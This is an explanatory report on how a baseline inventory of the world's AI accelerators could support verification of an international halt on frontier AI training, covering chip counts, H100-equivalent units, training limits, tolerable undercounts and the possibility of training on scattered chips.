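# Counting the world's AI accelerators before a worldwide training halt

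## What a baseline inventory is and why a worldwide halt needs one

A baseline inventory is an agreed list of the world's AI accelerators, the specialized processors for training and running AI models, that records who holds each one and where it is on a fixed date. If governments agreed to a worldwide halt on training frontier models, the most capable ones, they would check every later claim of compliance against this list. No such list exists. Companies know what they own and customs offices see part of what crosses their borders, but nobody has combined these records. The main public substitute is *AI chips*, a set of databases in which the research organization Epoch AI estimates chip sales and imports from company accounts and customs records.

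Inspectors can visit a data center, count its chips and confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model there, but only if they know the data center exists. They therefore need a list of sites. Even if every site on the list is in order, the halt holds only if the computing power missing from the list is too small to matter, and inspectors cannot determine that amount from the list alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that inspectors who cannot find hidden facilities end up supervising only what the parties chose to reveal.

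### Chips, operations and training runs

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The basic unit of their work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. In a training run, developers produce a model by running an enormous number of these operations over a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP used. A halt agreement would set a training limit, a number of FLOP that no run may exceed.

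Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is the common yardstick. Its rated speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who achieves 40% of that speed in practice gets about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP from one chip in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need 800 H100s for a year, or 9,600 for a month.

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them would mislead. Analysts instead divide each chip's rated speed by that of the H100 and add up the results as H100-equivalents. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. The number of chips shipped had risen by about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total computing power had doubled. The world stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

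Most accelerators sit in data centers, buildings that supply racks of servers with electricity and cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, while 100 H100s fit into a 12-meter container. Many data centers do no training and only run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. An inventory must include these data centers too, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a halt.

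### From the chip designer to the user

Several companies handle an accelerator before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuit, and a factory then makes the silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. After testing, a server maker installs the finished chips in servers, which it then sells.

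From that point, the chips can involve three parties. An owner buys the servers, an operator runs the building that houses them, and a user sends them work, often from another country. One company can fill all three roles, as the largest technology firms do, but different companies can also fill them. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who points to colocation operators, which provide the physical infrastructure for other firms' equipment and may know little about who finally uses it. An official who asks only one of the three parties will get a partial answer. The inventory has to record at least the owner and the site. The user's identity matters later, when inspectors want to know what the chips are doing.

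*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centers, partly because the upper part of the chip supply chain is narrow. It gives three other reasons: covert sites may be hard to detect, chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so no single building has to stand out.

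### One developer or the whole world

A single company's promise to stop training is comparatively simple to check. Inspectors need to list only the chips that the company owns or rents, because the promise doesn't cover anyone else's. They can build the list from the company's invoices, cloud contracts and electricity bills.

Commercial competition limits such a promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which no laboratory believes it can risk slowing down alone while its rivals continue. A worldwide halt would remove that objection, but inspectors would then have to establish that nobody anywhere is training above the limit, when any accelerator in existence could be used to do so.

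Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This requires subtracting verified use from a total, which is known for one site or company but not for the world. Suppose inspectors have verified chips equivalent to 19 million H100s. If the world holds 20 million, 1 million remain unverified, enough for 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If it holds 21 million, 2 million remain unverified. A 5% error in the total therefore doubles the unverified capacity, which determines whether the halt can hold.

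Scher and Thiergart agree that developers now train frontier models in a few conspicuous, very large data centers, but they doubt this would continue under a ban. Once large runs are illegal, a state that wants to cheat has good reason to split the work among many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. An inventory limited to the largest data centers could therefore miss the sites a violator would use.

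### Three tasks of control

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks, following a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025. Inspectors must find existing chips and bring them under monitoring, track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and make sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for a forbidden run. The baseline inventory is part of the first task and records its result as of a single cut-off date.

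If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips is necessary only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can no longer grow. If some new chips go to unmonitored sites, the baseline quickly goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that steady rate, roughly 60% of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold within the past twelve months. This makes the count somewhat easier, because most of the stock is recent and its sales records are fresh.

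Existing chips are also the weak point, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other two tasks have a crude last resort. Inspectors who cannot tell what a known facility is doing can cut its power, and governments that cannot track new chips can stop production at a handful of plants. There is no comparable fallback for chips that nobody can find. The search also becomes harder as the training limit falls, because a forbidden run then needs fewer chips and fits into smaller, more ordinary buildings. This ranking considers only technical feasibility. Legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside, could well make access to factories or known sites the harder problem in practice.

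They also compared eight published proposals for international control and found that the proposals focus more on the use of known chips than on finding unknown ones. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, which relies on holders to enter accurate information, but two contain no measure for finding hidden facilities.

For this reason a baseline has to be both correct and complete. Holders or states submit declarations, which are formal statements of the chips they have and where they are. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, for example if the 8,000 chips it lists are in the building. The declarations are complete if they include every chip that should have been declared. Inspectors can establish correctness by visiting and counting, and MIRI believes that such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. Checking completeness requires outside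 evidence, above all a figure for how many chips the factories made. The unaccounted stock is that figure minus the declared chips and those that holders can show were destroyed or no longer work. This calculation gives the size of the unaccounted stock but not its location. The stock may consist of smuggled chips, bookkeeping errors, or machines in a careless owner's warehouse.

### The political setting in 2026

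Two events in 2026 brought the subject closer to practical politics. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories believe the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They want the tools to exist in case governments need them, and a chip inventory would be one of those tools. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warnings about dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for reporting incidents,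 not comprehensive governance of the technology.

The public record from October to early December 2026 shows no sign of an official step towards a worldwide count. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing an agenda of incident warnings and good practice in testing models. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent presented an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions as a main result, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On the same trip, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

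Governments have taken or prepared several national measures that would record some chips, all of them for the sake of export control:

- Under a US rule in force since November 19, exporters need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to the law firm summary Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These reports could give Washington a running but partial record for five countries.
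- Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import, though only for chips that fall under US export controls. Its Digital Ministry expects to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027.
- The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would oblige chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors sold abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March, notes that on-site audits or inventories appear there as one option among several. Congress was still considering location trackers on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

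Even together, these measures would leave out most of the stock. The US bill covers exported chips, but Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10% more went to China, partly as Chinese-made chips, which US export records could not include.

### The order of the work

The makers of a baseline inventory first have to decide how accurate it must be, because that determines how small a hidden cluster is worth looking for and what each later step will cost. Next, they list the types of chip that count. Estimators can then use sales and production records to work out how many of these chips exist, ideally before any holder has declared anything, so that the total does not depend on the parties' honesty. They also have to locate the chips by assigning them to owners, countries and sites, and by tracing those that smugglers or resellers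 have moved out of the official records.

Declarations are most useful once such an estimate exists, because a state that understates its holdings then risks an obvious mismatch. Inspectors check the declarations on site and look for gaps by comparing totals and searching for undeclared locations. Governments must still decide whether to begin the halt only when the count is good enough, or to begin earlier and finish the count during the halt.

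## How many chips can go missing before the halt fails

An inventory is accurate enough if the chips missing from it could not carry out a forbidden training run. The training limit therefore determines how many H100-equivalents can go uncounted without endangering the halt. That number is in the tens of thousands for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only about eighty for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is far too few to show up in any estimate of the world stock.

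### From a training limit to a number of chips

The calculation is a single division:

chips needed = training limit / (speed × utilization × time)

Speed is the chip's rated FLOP per second, utilization is the share of that speed a developer achieves, and time is the length of the run in seconds. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 80 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the limit were ten times higher, a run at the limit would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time.

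The right value for time depends on how long a violator can work undisturbed. A year is suitable if the violator is in no hurry, but not if the run must finish between two reports. The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require each party to update its chip register at least every 90 days. A 90-day run needs about four times as many chips as a one-year run.

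| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s for a one-year run | Share of 20 million | H100s for a 90-day run | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 8 | 0.4 in a million | 32 | 1.6 in a million |
| 10^24 | 80 | 4 in a million | 320 | 16 in a million |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.004% | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 0.04% | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 0.4% | 320,000 | 1.6% |

The table somewhat overstates how many chips can go missing, because developers can get more work from each chip than it assumes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, which is 2.5 times the table's rate per chip. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also assumes 8-bit arithmetic for the largest data centers, but at 30% utilization,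 which gives 1.5 times the table's rate. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 32 chips would be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in one year, and 32,000 would be enough for 10^27. Negotiators who want a safety margin should divide the numbers in the table by two or three.

### The limits on offer

Four published proposals for an international agreement name a limit, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The MIRI draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) at 10^25, and both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) at 10^27. For a one-year run, the share of the world's chips that can go missing ranges from 0.0004% under the lowest limit to 0.4% under the highest.

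Scher and colleagues justify their low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They set it slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap is meant as a buffer against better training methods. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

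Many of those models are freely available for download, so no agreement could stop people from using them. The draft therefore adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is any further training of an existing model. One common type of server holds eight H100s and would reach that limit in a year. The draft also leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and under its own assumptions such a group would reach the limit in 73 days. The draft forbids these small groups from exceeding the limit, but a complete inventory of larger groups would not reveal it if they did.

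Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the cap at 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it ten times higher. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years to complete 10^27 operations. Under the rules in *A Narrow Path*, a hidden cluster would therefore break the speed cap long before it broke the training limit, so the halt could tolerate about 10,000 missing chips in one place, or 0.05% of the stock.

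A low limit gives more protection against dangerous models, but enforcing it would require counting 20 million chips more precisely than is possible. At 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, inspectors cannot show by subtraction that nobody has enough chips for a violation. They can only narrow the possibilities and then search for the sites. At 10^27 FLOP, a very good count could come close to ruling out a violation.

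### What a one percent error is worth

A 1% undercount of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would miss 200,000 of them. If one violator controlled all of these and could use them together, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough for two training runs at the highest proposed limit, or 2,500 at the lowest.

The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The missing 1% could do the equivalent of slightly more than one such run in 90 days, or five in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a violator who ran the missing chips for a year could train a model about one year ahead of Grok 4. Developers of newer models may already have passed that point without publishing the figures.

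An error of 1% would be excellent for an estimate built from company accounts and customs records, but it could still leave enough chips uncounted for a training run larger than any on record. The calculation assumes that the missing chips work and that someone can pool them. The second assumption is more doubtful, because chips missing from an inventory are unlikely to be in one building.

### Training on scattered chips

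In conventional training, groups of chips each process part of the data, calculate changes to the model's weights, and exchange the results before the next step. This requires very fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

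A government with a few large sites could get around this by laying its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber in the eastern United States. The run would take about 100 days, and the distance would add at most five. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But the sites draw 300 megawatts or more each, so they would be very hard to hide. Smaller hidden sites would more likely have to use ordinary connections.

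Researchers have greatly reduced how much data scattered sites need to exchange. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. Epoch AI reports that sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. Developers can reduce it further by sending each number with fewer digits or sending only the largest changes.

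The most relevant practical test for a halt is a training run that volunteers carried out over the public internet, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Participants could join and leave freely. Every 30 steps they uploaded their changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold, to commercial cloud storage for the others to download. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the lowest proposed training limit and five times the limit for post-training.

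The model performed about as well as older models of similar size trained in conventional data centers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6, against 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of scattering the chips, but it does show that slow connections did not ruin the result.

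Google has tested a version in which sites no longer wait for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the chips into eight groups and had a central program merge the changes from whichever groups had reported. The resulting models matched conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion parameters, with about a hundredth of the network traffic. Two further results would interest a violator with a mixed collection of chips:

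- The researchers combined two generations of Google's TPUs, whose speeds differed by 18% or more, without losing quality.
- When they let extra groups join for part of a run, up to four times the original number, the run finished in 62% of the usual time. Chips that are free only at night could contribute in this way.

The largest of these experiments trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the lowest training limit. The researchers also simulated hardware failures in systems of up to 2.4 million chips, but the real systems contained only thousands.

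#### Memory and the size of each site

Memory may restrict a violator more than bandwidth does. In DiLoCo and its successors, every site holds a complete copy of the model. At 16 bits each, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also requires space for gradients and for the optimizer, the program that decides how to adjust each parameter. Participants in the Covenant run therefore needed at least eight B200s, a newer and larger Nvidia chip. The 671 billion parameters of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would alone fill the memory of 17 H100s. This is one reason Scher and colleagues limit the total memory of unmonitored groups as well as their speed.

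A violator could instead divide the model among the sites, so that no site has to hold all of it. Epoch AI describes how the company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, but nobody has shown that the method works near frontier size. Some post-training is easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and training favors the successful ones. Most of the machines only have to generate attempts, so they need little contact with one another. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to post-train a model with 32 billion parameters. The 10^23 limit is therefore vulnerable both because a violation takes few chips and because those chips can be in different places.

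#### The price of scattering

Training on scattered chips also yields a weaker model for the same number of operations. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase divides it by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need six times the operations of a single data center to train an equally capable model. With the 200,000 missing chips split across that many sites, each site would have 20 chips, and the resulting model would match one trained conventionally with about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a little less than was used for Grok 4.

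That figure is only a rough guide. It is extrapolated from eight sites to more than a thousand times as many, and a group of 20 H100s could not hold a complete frontier model and everything needed to train it. The real efficiency loss could be much larger, but the run would still be illegal, because a training limit applies to the number of operations, however inefficiently they are used.

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips for it this decade. That doubt doesn't apply to a government that already owns hidden chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposed controls, finds it unclear whether training with little communication can keep up with the frontier. It also warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, and cites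 Al Ramiah and colleagues' doubts that restrictions on networking equipment would still help.

The number of chips an inventory can safely miss depends on the training limit. The Covenant run used about half of 10^24 FLOP, or about a twentieth of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that volunteer networks could grow enough to train with at least 50 times more compute, which would take them past both limits. At these levels, inspectors should assume that a violator can pool scattered chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger than the Covenant run, so at that limit inspectors can reasonably worry less about thousands of tiny sites and concentrate on groups of hundreds or thousands of chips.

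### How the tolerance changes during a halt

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the training limit at the same rate, and the tolerance would fall with it. A tolerance of 80,000 missing H100s at the start would shrink to about 3,000 after three years and 330 after five. If the parties left the limit unchanged, the tolerance would stay at 80,000, but a run just below the limit would produce a more capable model every year.

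The estimate comes from a period of unrestricted research. The MIRI draft would ban much of this research, which should slow the decline, though by how much is unknown. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold, according to the same 2024 estimate. A jump of that size would reduce a tolerance of 800 chips to about 110, perhaps before inspectors learned of it.

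A longer halt also gives hidden chips more time to run. A group of 8,000 H100s performs 10^26 operations in one year and would reach 10^27 in ten, if the chips lasted. Such long runs make sense only if algorithms stop improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a violator who uses one method throughout would do best with a run of about eleven months, because starting earlier means using an older method. The table's one-year column therefore applies if research continues. A successful research ban would make slower runs with fewer chips more attractive.

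As the world stock grows, a fixed limit on missing chips becomes a smaller percentage of the total. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the stock. If an agreement allowed factories to keep producing chips for permitted uses and the stock doubled to 40 million, a tolerance of 80,000 would fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. Faster chips also make the hidden hardware more compact, since 32,000 chips rated at 2.5 H100-equivalents each provide the computing power of 80,000 H100s.

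The missing chips are also less dangerous than their number suggests because some no longer work. Suppose that 2% of the 20 million have failed and that their owners threw them away without keeping records. The accounts would then show 400,000 missing H100-equivalents, enough on paper for 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, although none of them could run anything. Inspectors cannot subtract an assumed failure rate, because a violator could report working chips as broken. The MIRI draft therefore treats every broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. Good disposal records would remove much of this apparent gap.

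The missing chips may also belong to many unconnected owners. If 2,000 owners held 100 chips each, each owner could perform 1.25 × 10^24 operations in a year, which would break a limit of 10^24 FLOP but fall far short of 10^25. For limits above the lowest, the inspectors' main concern is therefore the largest number of chips under common control, including chips that their owners would rent out without asking questions.

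Chips cannot train a model while they are serving customers, so a violator whose chips are free half the time needs twice as many for the same training run. This is weak protection over a long halt, because the owner can stop serving customers whenever a secret run becomes more important.

### Errors in the total and errors about holders

An inventory can be wrong about how many chips exist or about who has them, and these errors affect a halt differently. Suppose the records assign 200,000 chips to one cloud company when another has them. If inspectors monitor both companies, the mistake does no harm, and they will correct it when they count the chips on site. The mistake is dangerous if inspectors don't monitor the company that has the chips. Even then, they would find 200,000 fewer chips than expected at the first company and know that something was wrong.

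Inspectors get no such warning if the estimated total is wrong. Suppose factories made 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but the estimate is 20 million. If holders declare 20 million and inspectors find them all, the accounts balance, but the other 200,000, the whole error in the estimate, remain hidden.

The uncertainty also makes a small gap hard to interpret. If the estimate is 20 million chips, give or take 1%, and inspectors have verified 19.9 million, anywhere from zero to 300,000 chips could be missing. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP and a one-year run, 300,000 would be almost four times the tolerance. An estimate that is too low lets a violation go unnoticed, while one that is too high leads inspectors to search for chips that don't exist, which is expensive and may cause false accusations. Estimators should therefore give the parties the upper end of their range as well as the most likely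 value.

Koopmanschap and Barten use both kinds of information to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is about twelve times the one-year tolerance for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. The bound holds only if the production figure is right. If factories made half a million more chips than estimated, the bound would rise by half a million, however carefully investigators had traced the rest.

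To judge whether a halt is holding, inspectors need the world total more than they need to know who holds the chips and where, because only the total limits how many chips could be undeclared. To find and stop a violator, they need the holders and locations. The total becomes less useful relative to this information as the training limit falls. At a limit of 10^27 FLOP, reducing the error in the total from 1% to 0.3% would bring the possible surplus below the one-year tolerance. At 10^25 FLOP, the same improvement would still leave room for 60,000 missing chips when 800 are enough to break the limit, and satellites can't reliably pick out a site with 800 chips. At that limit, governments would gain more from tracing individual sales and questioning resellers than from refining the world total.

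## Deciding which chips to count

Estimators can agree on every sale and still publish different totals if they count different things. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI estimated roughly 800,000. Epoch AI suggests that the government may have counted only chips from a purely Chinese supply chain, since Huawei long relied on imported silicon and memory. The difference of 600,000 chips amounts to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, five times what could safely go uncounted in a halt with a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators therefore have to agree, before anyone starts counting, on the unit, the types of chip to include, the smallest holding that an owner must declare, and how to treat chips that aren't running.

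### Units of capacity

A count of chips is the easiest figure to check, because inspectors can compare it with serial numbers. But even "one chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell-generation GPUs. According to Epoch AI, he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each package separately, so customers had received 3 million GPUs in the usual sense.

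H100-equivalents correct for differences in speed, but the result depends on how many bits the numbers being processed have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, on the grounds that large AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for training as well as inference. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

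US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. With speed in trillions of operations per second, an H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is about the same in either format and the choice of measure hardly matters. It does matter for chips that gain less from shorter numbers:

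- The Siyuan 590, an accelerator from the Chinese company Cambricon, is worth 0.26 H100s by its reported 8-bit speed but 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed.
- Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has no faster mode for 8-bit numbers. It counts as about a sixteenth of an H100 by Epoch AI's method and an eighth by TPP.

The measure can also change which of two holders looks larger. Suppose one company owns 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and another owns 400 TPU v7s. The first has two and a half times as many chips, but by 8-bit speed its chips are worth about 770 H100-equivalents and the second company's are worth about 920. TPP also ranks the second company higher.

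A third company with 5,000 H20s, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, would have only 750 H100-equivalents, yet its chips might serve more customers than the other two companies' chips combined. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of text, so inference speed often depends less on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at inference.

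The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is from Epoch AI's index of inference performance, introduced in November 2026, which includes memory and the links between chips.

For a halt on training, speed is still the better basis, because the training limit is a number of operations. Scher and colleagues choose H100-equivalents for this reason and argue that memory matters less. They also count operations on short numbers in full toward the limit, so a developer can't make a run look smaller by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

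Reinforcement learning weakens the case for counting chips by speed alone, because most of the machines it uses only run inference. A cluster of H20s could therefore contribute more to a forbidden post-training run than one would expect from its size in H100-equivalents. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the same accelerators can perform very differently in different configurations. It cites an Nvidia platform in which some chips handle the memory-intensive part of inference and others handle the arithmetic, which raises utilization without changing any chip's rated speed.

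The inventory can support more than one measure. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would list the type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and the connections between them. From these records, analysts could calculate any measure they need and recalculate it when training methods change. The parties have to agree on a single unit only for the cut-offs, and H100-equivalents are good enough for that if the agreement includes a fixed table of values for each type of chip.

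### Types of chip

A few recent products account for most of the world's AI computing power. The table shows roughly what several types contributed by the end of 2025. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's sales data, in some cases by simple multiplication, and the H20 figure comes from ChinaTalk.

| Type of chip | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 2.5 | 8.5 million | 42% |
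| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1 | 4 million | 20% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 930,000 | 5% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 0.35 and 0.77 | 710,000 | 3.5% |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 240,000–360,000 | 1–2% |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 224,000 | 1% |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 0.2 | 40,000–200,000 | 0.2–1% |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 35,000 | 0.2% |

The newest Nvidia chips top the list, with 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* No one disputes that current data-center accelerators belong in the inventory, but it is harder to decide whether to include chips that add little to the total.

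#### Older accelerators

The A100 dominated Nvidia's sales until late 2022. Its range in the table assumes that all $11.3 billion of Nvidia's AI computing revenue in the year to January 2023 came from A100s, sold at $10,000 to $15,000 each. The real number could be somewhat higher, because Nvidia had sold A100s since 2020, or somewhat lower, because it was already shipping some H100s by January 2023.

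Older chips are a small part of the stock. According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips already in use at the end of 2022 made up about one thirty-sixth of the total at the end of 2025, or 560,000 H100-equivalents. That is still seven times the one-year tolerance for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Old chips also tend to be the hardest to trace, since they have had the most time to change hands. A baseline should include them, although inspectors can reasonably deal with them last if the limit is high.

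#### Inference chips

Several companies design chips mainly for inference. Google makes a cheaper line of TPUs for this purpose alongside its training chips, and Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of which probably have a small fraction of an H100's computing power. A holder might ask to leave such chips out of the count because they aren't meant for training.

The difference is mostly in cost and memory. Scher and colleagues give 32 TPU v6e chips, from Google's cheaper line, as an example of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so each chip counts as more than half an H100. Exempting chips by their advertised purpose would also give manufacturers a reason to relabel them. A better rule is to count every data-center accelerator by its speed and exempt a type only after engineers have shown that it can't train a model.

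Public estimates omit some of these chips. Epoch AI doesn't track MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi or the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It estimates that the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's computing power in total. Leaving them out is sensible in a study of the industry, but 10% of the stock would be 2 million H100-equivalents, far too many to leave unexamined in a halt.

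#### Export versions

Nvidia sold three main chips designed to comply with successive US export rules. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100, and US officials banned their sale to China in October 2023. The H20 followed in early 2024. Exports of these chips made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while the United States allowed them. AMD's MI308X had a similar purpose but sold in much smaller numbers.

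The count should include all of them despite their reduced performance. Nvidia slowed the connections between H800s but kept their arithmetic about as fast as the H100's, so each H800 counts as almost one H100-equivalent. The H20 is much slower, but Chinese buyers probably acquired 1.5 million of them, and the combined speed of those chips is almost three times the one-year tolerance for a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

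#### Gaming GPUs

Consumer graphics cards use technology similar to that in AI accelerators, and some AI researchers train small models on them. Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need little communication could make training runs on consumer hardware practical.

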